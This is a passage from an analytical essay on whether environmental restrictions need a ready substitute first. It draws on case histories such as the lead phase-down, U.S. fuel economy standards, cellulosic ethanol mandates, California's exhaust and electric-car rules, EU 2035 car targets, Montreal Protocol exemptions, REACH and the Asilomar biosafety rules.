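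The engineers Calm and Didion warned that the success of CFCs had led some regulators and users to assume that an ideal refrigerant, with no environmental or safety problems, would be found. A refrigerant has to meet many requirements at once, and changing the molecule to remove one danger can introduce another. The electronics industry avoided this difficulty when it stopped looking for a similar chemical to clean circuit boards. DuPont had expected to sell it a new solvent, but manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or changed their production so that the boards needed no cleaning.

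## Fuel and electric-car standards: rules that held and rules that were relaxed

DuPont invested in CFC substitutes once it expected governments to keep tightening the rules. Refiners and carmakers have often had good reason to expect the opposite. American limits on lead in petrol became stricter, but the fuel economy standard for cars did not rise for two decades after 1990. Refiners never came close to using the volumes of cellulosic ethanol that Congress set in 2007, and California weakened its electric-car mandate several times. Credibility, meaning how far firms believe a rule will still be in force at its deadline, explains much of the difference between these rules, but not the ethanol shortfall.

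### Leaded petrol

Refiners could replace lead without a new invention. They had added it to petrol since the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, the fuel's resistance to burning too early in the engine. They could get the same octane from other additives, by running their existing equipment harder, or by installing new equipment, but all of these cost more. One new process was isomerisation, which rearranges straight molecules of five or six carbon atoms into branched ones with higher octane. An American refinery first installed it in 1972, and in 1986 a small unit cost about $2.6 million, which is not much for a refinery. By the time the limits on lead began to constrain refiners, the substitute was proven in use but still cost more than lead.

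The limits on lead in petrol did not look credible at first, because the EPA planned to start reducing the average lead content in 1975 but delayed until October 1979 (Newell and Rogers, 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*). Large refineries then had to average 0.8 grams of lead per gallon, falling to 0.5 a year later, while the smallest could use 2.65. The average covered both leaded and unleaded petrol, so a refinery could comply partly by selling more unleaded, which new cars with catalytic converters needed anyway.

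In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the limits on lead in petrol. It was widely expected to weaken them, but in October 1982 the EPA made them stricter. Many refiners, who had fought lead regulation since the 1920s, came to oppose the deregulation they had wanted. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, says this was because the public was firmly against it and because companies that had already paid for equipment to make unleaded petrol did not want competitors to escape the same expense. New evidence of lead's effects on health also made it hard for the administration to relax the limits.

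The new rule limited leaded petrol to an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, and it let refineries trade the rights to use lead. Suppose two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter. One has good equipment and needs only 0.6 grams per gallon, so it uses 60 million grams of its 110 million gram allowance and sells the rights to the other 50 million. The buyer can then put 1.6 grams in each gallon, and the average is still 1.1. Rights usually cost less than a cent per gram at first, so the buyer would usually pay less than $500,000 and could put off a much larger investment. Trading gave small refineries relief without increasing the total amount of lead.

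The EPA cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986. To ease the change, it let refiners save unused rights from 1985 and use them until the end of 1987. They saved 10.6 billion grams' worth. Rights traded between refineries covered about 7 per cent of the lead used in the third quarter of 1983 and more than half by the second quarter of 1987. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that trading and saving rights together cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. The scheme also attracted hundreds of businesses the EPA had not expected, mostly large service stations that diluted leaded petrol with alcohol and sold the rights this created. Their reports were full of errors, and the agency struggled to check them.

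Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, studied which refineries installed isomerisation, and when. They followed 378 refineries, almost every one in the country, from 1971 to 1995, and 63 of them adopted it. To measure how strict the rules were for a refinery, they used the formula

S ln(B/L) + (1 − S) ln(B/U)

where S is the share of petrol sold in the region that was leaded, L is the lead allowed in a gallon of it, B is the 3 grams that refiners used before regulation, and U is the 0.05 grams allowed in unleaded. The logarithms reflect the chemistry, since each further gram of lead adds less octane than the one before. The measure runs from 0 with no regulation to about 4.1 when all petrol is unleaded.

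An increase of a tenth of the full scale was associated with refineries adopting isomerisation about 40 per cent faster. Kerr and Newell estimate that in a region where half the petrol was leaded, cutting the limit from 1.1 grams to 0.1 would raise the measure from about 2.5 to 3.7 and make adoption about 2.6 times as fast. They conclude that the rules, including the requirement that new cars use unleaded petrol, can explain virtually all the adoption. That may be a little strong, because other things changed as the rules tightened through most of the period. But isomerisation had almost no purpose except to raise octane, so it is hard to think of another reason for so many refineries to buy it.

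Trading affected which refineries invested. Under a fixed limit, a small refinery with high costs might have to install new equipment, but under trading it could buy rights instead. The gap in adoption between low-cost and high-cost refineries was much wider in the years when refiners could trade. Newell and Rogers point out that the study does not show whether trading increased adoption overall. A uniform limit might have made more refineries invest, at greater expense.

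The phase-down is good evidence that a rule can spread a known technology but weak evidence that a rule can create one. The limits on refineries account for only about 36 per cent of the fall in lead use between 1979 and 1988, and most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded petrol. The formal ban took effect in 1996, when hardly any lead remained in petrol, so someone who looked only at the ban would conclude that the substitute had come first. Additives including MTBE supplied about a third of the octane lost in the final stage, but MTBE later contaminated drinking water in several states.

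### Fuel economy while the standard stood still

American fuel economy standards set a minimum average for the cars each manufacturer sells in a year. Congress introduced them after the 1973 oil crisis. The minimum for passenger cars rose from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1990, then stayed there for twenty years. Light trucks, which include most sport utility vehicles, had a lower standard that rose by about a tenth between 1990 and the late 2000s.

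Engineers kept improving cars during those years, as Knittel (2011) showed in *Automobiles on Steroids*. He used data on nearly every model sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006 to estimate an equation of the form

ln(mpg) = T + β₁ ln(weight) + β₂ ln(horsepower) + β₃ ln(torque) + other features

The T term takes a different value each year. If a car from 2006 goes further on a gallon than an earlier car with the same weight, power and other features, the difference appears in T. The rise in T therefore measures how much more efficient cars could have become if carmakers had kept those features the same.

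Between 1980 and 2006, vehicle technology improved enough to raise fuel economy by nearly 60 per cent, but the actual increase was 15 per cent. Carmakers used most of the progress to make vehicles faster and heavier. Between 1980 and 2004, the average new passenger car gained 80 per cent in horsepower and 12 per cent in weight, while its fuel economy improved by less than 6.5 per cent. For passenger cars, Knittel estimates that 10 per cent less weight goes with over 4 per cent better fuel economy, and 10 per cent less horsepower with 2.7 per cent. Buyers also moved to light trucks, whose share of sales rose from about 20 per cent to 51 per cent.

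Technical progress was fastest in the early 1980s, when the standards were rising quickly. Petrol was also expensive then, so the data can't separate the effects of the rules and the price. By 2004 petrol was 30 per cent cheaper in real terms than in 1980, and both reasons to save fuel had weakened. Some of what Knittel measures as progress might also be carmakers spending more on each engine, though his checks suggest this makes little difference.

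After the fuel-economy standard stopped rising, carmakers kept improving their engines but used the improvements for whatever customers would pay for, as the theory of directed technical change would predict. The technology for more efficient cars was therefore already in production when Congress raised the target in 2007, to a fleet average of 35 miles per gallon by 2020. Knittel calculated that carmakers could meet it at their usual rate of progress if they stopped adding weight and power and reversed less than a quarter of the increase since 1980. Meeting the target depended much more on using existing technology differently than on inventing new technology.

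### Cellulosic ethanol

The same 2007 law included a rule that did depend on invention. American ethanol comes mostly from maize, whose starch breaks down easily into sugars that yeast can ferment. Congress wanted fuel from grasses and farm waste, which would emit less greenhouse gas. But these materials consist largely of cellulose, which is much harder to break down into sugar. Nobody produced cellulosic fuel on a commercial scale in 2007, but the law required refiners and importers to use 100 million gallons in 2010 and rapidly increasing amounts after that.

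The table compares these volumes, in millions of gallons, with forecasts by the EPA and the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. The law's volumes are in ethanol equivalent. Most of the figures come from the D.C. Circuit's *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013).

| Year | Required by the 2007 law | EIA forecast | EPA forecast | Produced |
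|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 6.9 | 8.7 | about 0.02 |

The forecasts mattered because each year the EPA had to predict production and, if the prediction was below the volume in the law, lower the requirement to match. For 2012 it lowered the requirement by about 98 per cent. The oil industry's trade association still sued, because refiners would have to pay for failing to buy fuel that did not exist.

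The EPA had openly leaned towards a high estimate. It said it was balancing uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry", and it worried that a low figure would depress the market. Judge Williams ruled that the law required a prediction of what would actually happen. The EPA could disagree with the EIA and could use what fuel producers told it if it treated their claims with caution, but it could not deliberately favour overestimates over underestimates. The EPA later also agreed to reconsider its 2013 requirement.

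Williams also explained that the law was not technology-forcing in the usual sense, because it put pressure on refiners while other companies had the expertise and stood to profit. He summed up the policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers."

This can't be the whole explanation, because the exhaust limits of 1970 also threatened the catalyst makers' customers, the carmakers. A carmaker without a converter might have had no cars to sell, so it had a strong reason to pay for research and place large orders. A refiner without cellulosic ethanol could still sell petrol. When the EPA lowered the requirement, the law also made it offer refiners credits for sale in place of the fuel, at a price set by formula, which limited what a refiner would pay a producer.

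The guaranteed market was therefore worth less than it appeared. A producer that succeeded could expect to sell its fuel, but only up to a certain price, and nobody had shown that a full-sized plant could make it at that price. Catalytic converters, by contrast, existed as working prototypes when Congress acted. In the earlier model of a firm and a legislature, the chance that research would succeed was probably too low, and no promise about demand could change that. Later events support this reading. Abengoa, POET-DSM and DuPont opened large American plants in 2014 and 2015, and all three plants had stopped making ethanol by the end of 2019, although the mandate was still law.

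### California's electric-car mandate

In January 1990 General Motors showed an electric car called the Impact in Los Angeles, and in April it said it would put the car into production. In September California's air regulators required that, from 1998, 2 per cent of the cars the seven largest carmakers offered in the state produce no exhaust emissions, which in practice meant battery cars. The share would rise to 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. The substitute at that point was GM's working prototype, which ran on lead-acid batteries, the kind that start an ordinary car.

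Carmakers argued that such batteries were too heavy and gave too little range, and a panel of experts advised the state that better ones would not be ready by 1998. In 1996 the regulators dropped all requirements for the years before 2003. In return, the carmakers promised to put a limited number of electric cars on the road and to sell cleaner petrol cars across the country. The regulators later let very clean petrol cars and hybrids count towards the 10 per cent. Carmakers sued, a federal judge blocked the rule in 2002, and the next year the regulators let companies comply partly by building a small number of hydrogen cars. By then carmakers had put only a few thousand electric cars on the road. General Motors leased about a thousand, then took them back and crushed most of them.

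Whether the mandate advanced batteries is still disputed. Its defenders can point out that in January 1991, four months after California acted, the three big American carmakers set up a battery research consortium with some federal funding. Nickel-metal hydride batteries took the General Motors car's range past 100 miles, and early hybrids such as Toyota's Prius used the same chemistry.

However, the batteries that eventually made electric cars competitive were a different type, lithium-ion. Sony began selling them in 1991 for portable electronics, and for years afterwards sales of phones and laptops paid for most of their improvement. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on thousands of small cells of the kind used in laptops. California's mandate contributed little to the development of that chemistry. A firmer deadline in the 1990s would probably have produced more cars with nickel batteries,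 many of them sold at a loss, but it might not have brought cheap lithium batteries much sooner.

California's weakened mandate did more for electric cars at the next stage, when it helped Tesla survive long enough to produce at scale. By the 2010s, a carmaker that sold too few electric cars could buy credits from one that sold more than required. Tesla made its first quarterly profit, $11 million, in early 2013, and earned about $68 million from selling these credits in the same quarter.

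### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Electric cars now have the highest grade of availability. Manufacturers produce millions a year, and about one in six new cars sold in the European Union in 2025 was fully electric. Yet governments on both sides of the Atlantic are relaxing restrictions on petrol cars. This suggests that even if a restriction requires an available substitute, having one is not enough to keep the restriction in place.

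In 2023 the EU decided that new cars must emit no carbon dioxide from 2035, which in effect ends sales of new petrol and diesel cars. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring only a 90 per cent cut from 2021 levels, with carmakers offsetting the rest, for instance by using low-carbon steel. Padeanu's *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035* reports that the largest political groups in the European Parliament agreed on 87.5 per cent in October 2026. The Parliament's environment committee adopted that figure in November by 48 votes to 30. Credits for steel made in the EU could cover up to another 7.5 per cent, according to the Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026).

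A standard requiring an 87.5 per cent cut in emissions is still very demanding, but it no longer bans petrol cars. If the remaining petrol cars emitted as much as the average new car did in 2021, they could make up an eighth of sales. If they were plug-in hybrids with half those official emissions, they could make up a quarter.

The rule may be relaxed further. *Țăile UE, aproape de un acord* (Marin, 2026) reported that in early December the member states were close to an agreement that would relax the targets but add stricter conditions on production. On 7 December, *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (Euronews, 2026) described a plan to drop the duty to offset the last 10 per cent. *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita* (Durán, 2026) reported that the Parliament had planned a further vote for the same month. The law still requires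 a cut of 100 per cent until the Parliament and the member states agree on a final text.

Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) attributes the change to heavy pressure from carmakers and national governments. Competition from China helps explain that pressure. Chinese companies make many of the cheapest electric cars and most of the batteries, so European manufacturers fear losing sales to them if petrol cars disappear. Electric cars are an available substitute, but the regulated companies are not best placed to profit from them. Some would still gain from a firm rule. Volvo, which now has a Chinese owner, signed an open letter in 2025 asking the EU to keep the 2035 target. Half a century earlier, it was the first carmaker to meet America's strictest exhaust limits.

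The United States has retreated further. In 2022 California decided that 35 per cent of new cars in the 2026 model year, and all of them by 2035, must be electric, hydrogen or plug-in hybrid. California is the only state that may set its own exhaust rules, which other states can then copy, but it needs a waiver from the EPA. The EPA granted one in December 2024. In June 2025 President Trump signed a congressional resolution revoking it, and California and several other states sued the same day. The next month Congress cut the fine for missing the federal fuel economy standards to zero.

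The federal standards are now much weaker too. On 25 September 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration signed a final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), in which it says the earlier standards distorted the market and went beyond the law. Regulators had projected that new vehicles would average 50.4 miles per gallon by the 2031 model year, but they now expect only 34.9, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). The new figure is close to the target Congress set in 2007 for 2020.

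The rule also changes the standards for model years 2022 to 2026, most of which carmakers have already sold. This may harm credibility more than the lower future targets do. Companies that beat the old standards earned credits they could sell to companies that fell short, but with no fine to avoid, companies have little reason to buy the credits. The next time a government sets a strict standard, carmakers will remember that complying early brought little benefit.

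### Why a firm might hold back

Besides investing less, a company that expects a government to retreat may have a reason to make the retreat more likely. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) modelled rules that require firms to invest well before the rules take effect. If the firms have not invested by the deadline, enforcing the rule can be very costly for society, so a government may not want to carry out its threat. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) applied game theory to car exhaust rules.

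A simple calculation shows how much the threat of retreat matters. Suppose that complying with a rule costs a carmaker C, and that if it does not comply, it pays a fine F unless the government relaxes the rule. If r is the chance of relaxation, the carmaker complies only if

F > C/(1 − r)

If complying costs $240 million (C) and the chance that the government relaxes the rule (r) is 0.2, a fine of just over $300 million is enough to make complying cheaper than breaking the rule. If r is 0.8, the fine has to exceed $1.2 billion. Raising the fine doesn't always solve the problem, because a larger fine may make the government more likely to relax the rule. The 1970 Clean Air Act set a penalty of up to $10,000 per car, or $40 billion for a company selling four million cars a year, which few people expected the government to collect.

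C, the cost of complying, may also be larger than it looks. When a company shows what it can do, it gives regulators grounds for stricter rules, and the cost of meeting those rules is part of C. General Motors showed its electric prototype in January 1990, and by September California was requiring every large carmaker to sell electric cars. Other companies could have concluded that it was safer to hide a promising prototype.

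Regulators know that companies have this motive, so they tend to discount their complaints. According to a report for the California Air Resources Board, the car industry typically opposes new exhaust rules as infeasible or too expensive, but the effect on vehicle costs has mostly been modest or gradual. The board is not neutral on this question. But if a regulator no longer believes what a company says about feasibility, only the company's results can persuade it, so slow progress in the laboratory helps the company's case.

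Competition makes this strategy risky. If one carmaker meets the standard, r falls sharply for the rest, and those that held back face a fine and a rival with a head start. Holding back works best if the companies agree on it. The Department of Justice alleged such an agreement in its 1969 suit against the carmakers. According to the complaint, they had agreed in the 1950s to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free, so that no company would gain an advantage by inventing something first. They had also allegedly coordinated the dates for installing new devices. When California approved converters from outside companies in 1964, the carmakers found that they could fit their own exhaust controls a year earlier than they had said.

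It is usually difficult to prove that a company held back, because a company hiding its progress looks much the same to a regulator as one that has made none. General Motors' critics saw the crushed electric cars as proof that it had wanted the programme to fail. The company said that too few people wanted the cars, which was believable given their range and cost in the 1990s.

### What the successful rules had in common

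The table compares the rules by how far along each substitute was when governments acted and by who would have lost if governments had relaxed the rules.

| Rule | Best substitute at the time | Who would lose from a retreat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead limits of 1982 | Proven in use, but costlier than lead | Refiners that had already invested | Tightened, then a ban in 1996 |
| Fuel economy standard for cars, 1990 | More efficient engines already in production | Few American carmakers | No increase for twenty years |
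| Cellulosic ethanol volumes of 2007 | Known process, no commercial plant | A few small producers | Almost entirely waived |
| California's mandate of 1990 | Working prototype | Nobody with much influence until Tesla | Relaxed several times |
| EU rule for 2035 | Produced at scale | Electric-car makers, many of them Chinese | Still law, but close to being relaxed |

A rule seems to achieve little unless the substitute has at least reached a working prototype. The ethanol mandate was set before that stage and achieved very little, although Congress left it in place. Once a prototype exists, the quality of the substitute is a poor predictor of whether the rule will last. Refiners had a less attractive alternative to lead in 1982 than carmakers have to petrol engines today, yet the lead limits became stricter.

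Some large refiners defended the lead limits. They had invested before the political challenge came, partly because the early limits were easy enough to meet, so they had as much to lose from relaxing the limits as their competitors had to gain. DuPont was in a similar position once it had built factories for CFC substitutes. European carmakers have also invested heavily in electric cars, but most still earn more from petrol cars and fear Chinese competition, so their investment has not made them defend the rule.

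How a government treats firms that fall behind also matters. Refineries that could not meet the lead limit bought rights from those that could, which rewarded the sellers and kept the overall limit in place. When California relaxed its electric-car rule in 1996, it excused every carmaker, including any that might have been ready.

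## Laws that take effect only when a substitute is ready

A legislature that doubts whether industry will be ready can pass a conditional restriction, which takes effect only once a regulator has certified a substitute or somebody has shown that one exists. California passed one for car exhausts in 1960, ten years before Congress set limits that no car could meet. Other laws impose the ban first and then exempt users who have no alternative. Both kinds of law are partly based on the claim that a substitute must come before a ban, so their results can help show what happens when a government acts on that claim.

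### Why a substitute makes a restriction easier to pass

Much of the opposition to a ban comes from people who would have to do without the product or pay more for a replacement. A cheap substitute removes most of their complaint, as pump sprays did when the United States banned CFC aerosols. It also helps officials answer critics who say the requirement is impossible to meet. After carmakers announced how they would meet California's exhaust standards, a federal health official told a congressional subcommittee that their plans showed national control was technically possible, according to a document published by the University of Michigan. He could not have made that argument a few years earlier. In 1965 Congress gave his department the power to set national standards, which applied from the 1968 models, though his argument may not have decided any votes.

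A substitute can also divide an industry that had been united against regulation. In March 1962 Chrysler's engineers worked out that they could meet California's standards with a leaner fuel mixture and different spark timing, which they called the Cleaner Air Package. American carmakers had an unwritten policy of announcing and adopting pollution controls together, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a chronology that draws on documents obtained by a federal grand jury. Chrysler angered the others by testing its package on 1,000 cars sold to Californians. In January 1964 it began supplying cars with the package to Los Angeles County, which said it would buy no other Chryslers for its 4,000-vehicle fleet. Ford's president complained that "Chrysler is playing us as suckers", and Ford started fitting controls to cars it sold to the county. But by Ford's account, Chrysler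 apologized in February and said it wanted to cooperate again.

Companies that make a substitute gain customers when the old product is banned, so they have a reason to support the ban. DuPont came to support a CFC treaty partly for this reason. Later, drug companies with patents on CFC-free asthma inhalers urged the American government to stop allowing CFC inhalers, which competitors sold as cheap generics. Sales of CFC inhalers for albuterol, the most common asthma drug, ended in the United States at the end of 2008. The switch raised the average out-of-pocket cost of an albuterol prescription for privately insured patients from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.

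All these restrictions passed, so they say little about how many others failed for lack of a substitute.

### California's two-device rule

California's 1960 law set up a Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board to test exhaust devices. A year after the board certified two devices, the state would refuse to register most new cars without one. The California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961) explains that the board also had to consider a device's cost and durability, and could exempt classes of vehicle for which no device was available. The state's standards allowed 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5 per cent carbon monoxide in the exhaust, about 80 and 60 per cent below the respective levels from a car without controls.

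*Control of Automobile Emissions*, by Kennedy and Weekes, two lawyers for Los Angeles County, describes the argument over why the law required two devices. One purpose was to stop a single manufacturer from charging a monopoly price. The state's attorney general thought the legislature also wanted to encourage research, since inventors were working on some forty-four devices. He therefore ruled that two companies making the same device would not meet the requirement. Opponents replied that if doctors had held back the Salk polio vaccine until a competitor developed another, many more children would have been crippled.

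How much requiring a second device delays a rule depends on how many firms are trying to develop one. If four firms each have an independent, even chance of developing an acceptable device, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 per cent, and the chance that at least two succeed is 69 per cent. With only two firms, the chances are 75 and 25 per cent.

California had enough firms, as four partnerships applied for approval in 1961. Most were between a chemical company and a maker of car parts. The four spent about $20 million on their devices, according to TIME's *Clearing the Air*. The dates in the table come from the board's resolutions, reprinted in a filing at the U.S. Supreme Court.

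| System | Application | Approval | Used on new cars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvin and Universal Oil Products: catalytic converter | February 1961 | June 1964 | No |
| American Machine and Foundry and Chromalloy: afterburner | March 1961 | June 1964 | No |
| W. R. Grace and Norris-Thermador: catalytic converter | May 1961 | June 1964 | No |
| Walker and American Cyanamid: catalytic converter | September 1961 | June 1964 | No |
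| Chrysler: engine adjustments | July 1963 | November 1964 | Yes |
| Ford: air pump | September 1964 | July 1965 | Yes |
| General Motors: air pump | October 1964 | July 1965 | Yes |
| American Motors: air pump | October 1964 | July 1965 | Yes |

The board was willing to approve a device, and so start the law's timetable, when it was closer to a good prototype than to a product proven in use. The afterburner, which burned off the pollutants with a flame, had met the emission standards. But the board's staff reported that they lacked a final warranty, a definite price and adequate data on its life beyond 12,000 miles. They still recommended approving it, if its makers sent monthly progress reports, and said they were relying on the carmakers to scale up production and adapt the device to different models.

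### Were the carmakers suddenly ready?

The usual account is that carmakers insisted they could not meet the standards before the 1967 models, then found they could as soon as outsiders had working devices. The dates support this. On 10 March 1964 the Automobile Manufacturers Association, the carmakers' trade body, announced 1967 as its members' goal. The board's approval of the four outside devices on 17 June made exhaust controls compulsory for the 1966 models. On 12 August the four largest American carmakers told the board that they would fit their own controls to most of those models.

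In those eight weeks the carmakers had lost the ability to stop the rule from taking effect, but the technology had not changed much. Chrysler had applied for approval a year earlier, and engineers from General Motors and Ford had described their air pumps at a conference in March 1962. The pumps blew fresh air into the hot exhaust so that more of the fuel burned. In January 1964 the engineering committee of the carmakers' association, aware that the board would probably soon approve two devices, had resolved to delay compliance until 1967. A memo in March repeated the objective of "holding the line". It suggested that if the board approved two converters, the companies would probably have to say that there was too little engineering time to fit them to the 1966 models. There may well have been too little time to fit another company's converter, but the carmakers had systems of their own.

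In its 1969 suit against the carmakers, the Justice Department also accused them of lying about what was possible. It alleged that they gave way only because outsiders had developed similar devices, as TIME's *Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported. The carmakers denied it and settled, so no court tested the allegation. Still, the August announcement is hard to explain without the June approvals.

The outsiders had made the law take effect, but no carmaker adopted any of their four devices, partly because of price. Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* gave the device makers' estimates as £18 to £43 installed, or about $50 to $120 at the time, while TIME put the carmakers' systems at up to $50. In September 1965 the board also restricted the outsiders' certificates, because the legislature had ruled out compulsory annual servicing and the board doubted that the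 devices would still meet the standards after a year without it.

Outsiders might have sold devices for used cars instead, which they could do without a carmaker's consent. But the legislature had capped the price at $65 including installation, and the approved afterburner cost about $85 to $90. Norris-Thermador had talked of selling a device for $65, but in March 1966 the head of Los Angeles County's air pollution agency told legislators that the company was reluctant to invest millions of dollars while the law still required two approved devices and might change again. The legislature later let a single device trigger the requirement if it cost no more than $65, needed no more than $15 of maintenance a year, lasted 50,000 miles, and came from a company willing to license it to others.

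The two-device rule brought exhaust controls a year earlier than the carmakers wanted, but not the better technology. Chrysler's adjustments worked badly without regular maintenance, and they made the engine run hotter, which produced more nitrogen oxides. The Pop History Dig, a popular history website, reports that most of the outside companies stopped or shelved their converter programmes once they learned that California would certify Chrysler's package. A rule that accepts any adequate substitute favours whoever can produce the cheapest one, in this case the carmakers who had resisted controls.

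A later version of the California Code dealt with monopoly without delaying the rule. It gave the maker of the first certified device the option, among others, of signing whatever licensing agreements the state thought necessary for competition until a second device appeared.

### Exemptions under the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol, a ban takes effect on a fixed date whether or not every user has an alternative. A government can ask for an exemption for an essential use. A panel of technical experts reviews the request and makes a recommendation, and the member governments decide at their annual meeting. They approve a specific quantity for a specific year, so a company that wants to keep using the chemical has to justify its need again for later years.

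Asthma inhalers were the main essential use. They relied on CFCs to push the drug into the lungs, and most patients had no replacement when rich countries phased out CFCs in 1996, as APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016) recounts. Drug companies had to reformulate each medicine for a new propellant, redesign the valves, and run clinical trials. The treaty's members required companies seeking exemptions to show they were working on alternatives. Governments also closed the exemption one drug at a time, listing the active ingredients for which patients now had suitable CFC-free inhalers.

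Replacing CFCs in inhalers took about twenty years. The last exemptions were for 2015, according to *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols*, an industry publication. That is long for a temporary measure, but inhalers used only a small share of the world's CFCs, and an abrupt ban would have left patients without medicine. Most of the new inhalers use HFC-134a, the same greenhouse gas that replaced CFCs in refrigerators. The industry says their effect on the climate is 90 per cent smaller than that of CFC inhalers.

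The exemption for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, was more generous. Rich countries had to phase it out by 2005, but governments could ask for a "critical use" exemption if losing the gas would cause significant market disruption and farmers had no feasible alternative. In the United States, growers requested amounts, the treaty's members approved a total, and the EPA divided it each year, as EPA's *Exemptions from the Class I Phaseout* describes. The American exemption for 2005 was more than a third of what the country had used in 1991. The exemption shrank year by year, and American growers received their last one for 2016.

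The two exemptions allowed very different amounts because "feasible" includes economically feasible. A strawberry grower could usually name another way of treating the soil, but it might cost more or kill fewer pests, and growers knew far more about these drawbacks than the diplomats did. Yearly review at least made the members reconsider whether the alternatives were feasible. If they had granted a permanent exemption in 2005, farmers would have had much less reason to try the alternatives.

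### REACH authorisation

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007 and applies a similar test to many more users. The EU puts particularly dangerous substances on a list, each with a "sunset date" after which nobody may use the substance without an authorisation, apart from some exempted uses. A company applying for an authorisation can show that it controls the risk adequately. If it can't, it must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency give opinions, and the European Commission decides. An authorisation usually comes up for review after four, seven or twelve years.

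The company that wants to keep using the chemical writes the analysis of alternatives. It knows its own process better than the committees do, but it would rather not find a substitute. In 2016 the Commission authorised a pigment maker to keep selling lead chromate pigments, which give some paints and road markings a strong yellow or red. The committees had also heard from makers of rival pigments, who had a commercial interest in saying that a substitute existed. Sweden sued, pointing out that alternatives were already in use. The General Court annulled the authorisation in 2019, and the EU's highest court upheld that ruling in 2021. The General Court held that the applicant must prove there is no suitable alternative, so the Commission cannot grant an authorisation while real doubt remains.

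It is hard to measure how much substitution REACH authorisation has caused. The Chemicals Agency has reported large falls in the use of listed substances, and companies have told it in surveys that the law was a reason to switch. But many of these substances faced other restrictions or were already in decline, and the figures include no comparison with similar chemicals that the EU did not regulate. The Commission's approval of nearly every application is weak evidence that the law has failed, because companies with an easy alternative mostly switched before the sunset date and never applied.

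Too many hard cases can overwhelm the authorisation system. Chromium trioxide, which causes cancer, is used to plate metal in workshops across Europe. A single European Commission authorisation covered many of them, but the EU's highest court annulled most of it in 2023 because the Commission had not properly assessed the risks and alternatives. The Commission then asked the European Chemicals Agency to draft an ordinary restriction to replace authorisation for chromium trioxide and related chemicals.

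### The weakened bacteria of 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert genes from one organism into another, usually into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that bacteria carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape from the laboratory and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the risk. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions, but that some experiments should wait until someone had developed a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

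Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, set out to make a strain that could not survive outside the laboratory. His strain needed nutrients that the gut does not supply, and bile killed it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued binding rules for its grant holders in June 1976. A strain qualified only if no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep the inserted genes alive outside laboratory conditions. The NIH certified Curtiss's strain, called χ1776 after the bicentenary of American independence, in December 1976, 22 months after Asilomar.

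California's carmakers had saved money for as long as the board lacked two devices. At Asilomar the scientists had agreed to stop until the substitute was ready, so the delay held back the people who most wanted to go ahead, and some did not wait. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries the gene into the bacterium) that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid.

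Scientists used the weakened strain for only a few years. It was difficult to grow, and Curtiss's own experiments had persuaded him that the ordinary laboratory strain was already too weak to survive in people, as he wrote in an open letter to the head of the NIH in April 1977. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1979 and soon exempted most experiments with the ordinary strain. The search for a safer substitute had produced good evidence that researchers didn't need one. The restriction would already have been in place if the search had shown that they did.

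### Bans that passed without a substitute

In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. An aircraft at that speed makes a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the government had subjected Oklahoma City to 1,253 booms over six months, and about a quarter of the residents said they could never learn to live with them. At the time of the ban, no quiet supersonic airliner existed, and no other vehicle could cross the country in two hours.

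The ban on supersonic flight passed because almost nobody lost anything they already had. Congress had stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Concorde, the British and French one, did not carry passengers until 1976. The flights would have saved a few rich travellers some time but exposed millions of people to sonic booms. The ban was still in force more than fifty years later, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in June 2025. Safer substitutes had begun to appear by then, and they became an argument for lifting the ban. An American company had flown a small supersonic jet without an audible boom reaching the ground, and NASA was about to test an aircraft designed to make a much quieter boom.

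Prohibition is a harder test, because tens of millions of Americans drank. The Eighteenth Amendment banned making and selling alcoholic drinks from January 1920, and nobody offered drinkers a legal replacement. The Anti-Saloon League, a disciplined campaign group, had spent years electing sympathetic legislators from both parties. The First World War helped its cause by making it unpatriotic to use grain for beer, especially beer from brewers with German names. The government did have a substitute for the revenue from alcohol taxes, which had supplied about a third of federal revenue before 1913, when the new income tax began to make them less important.

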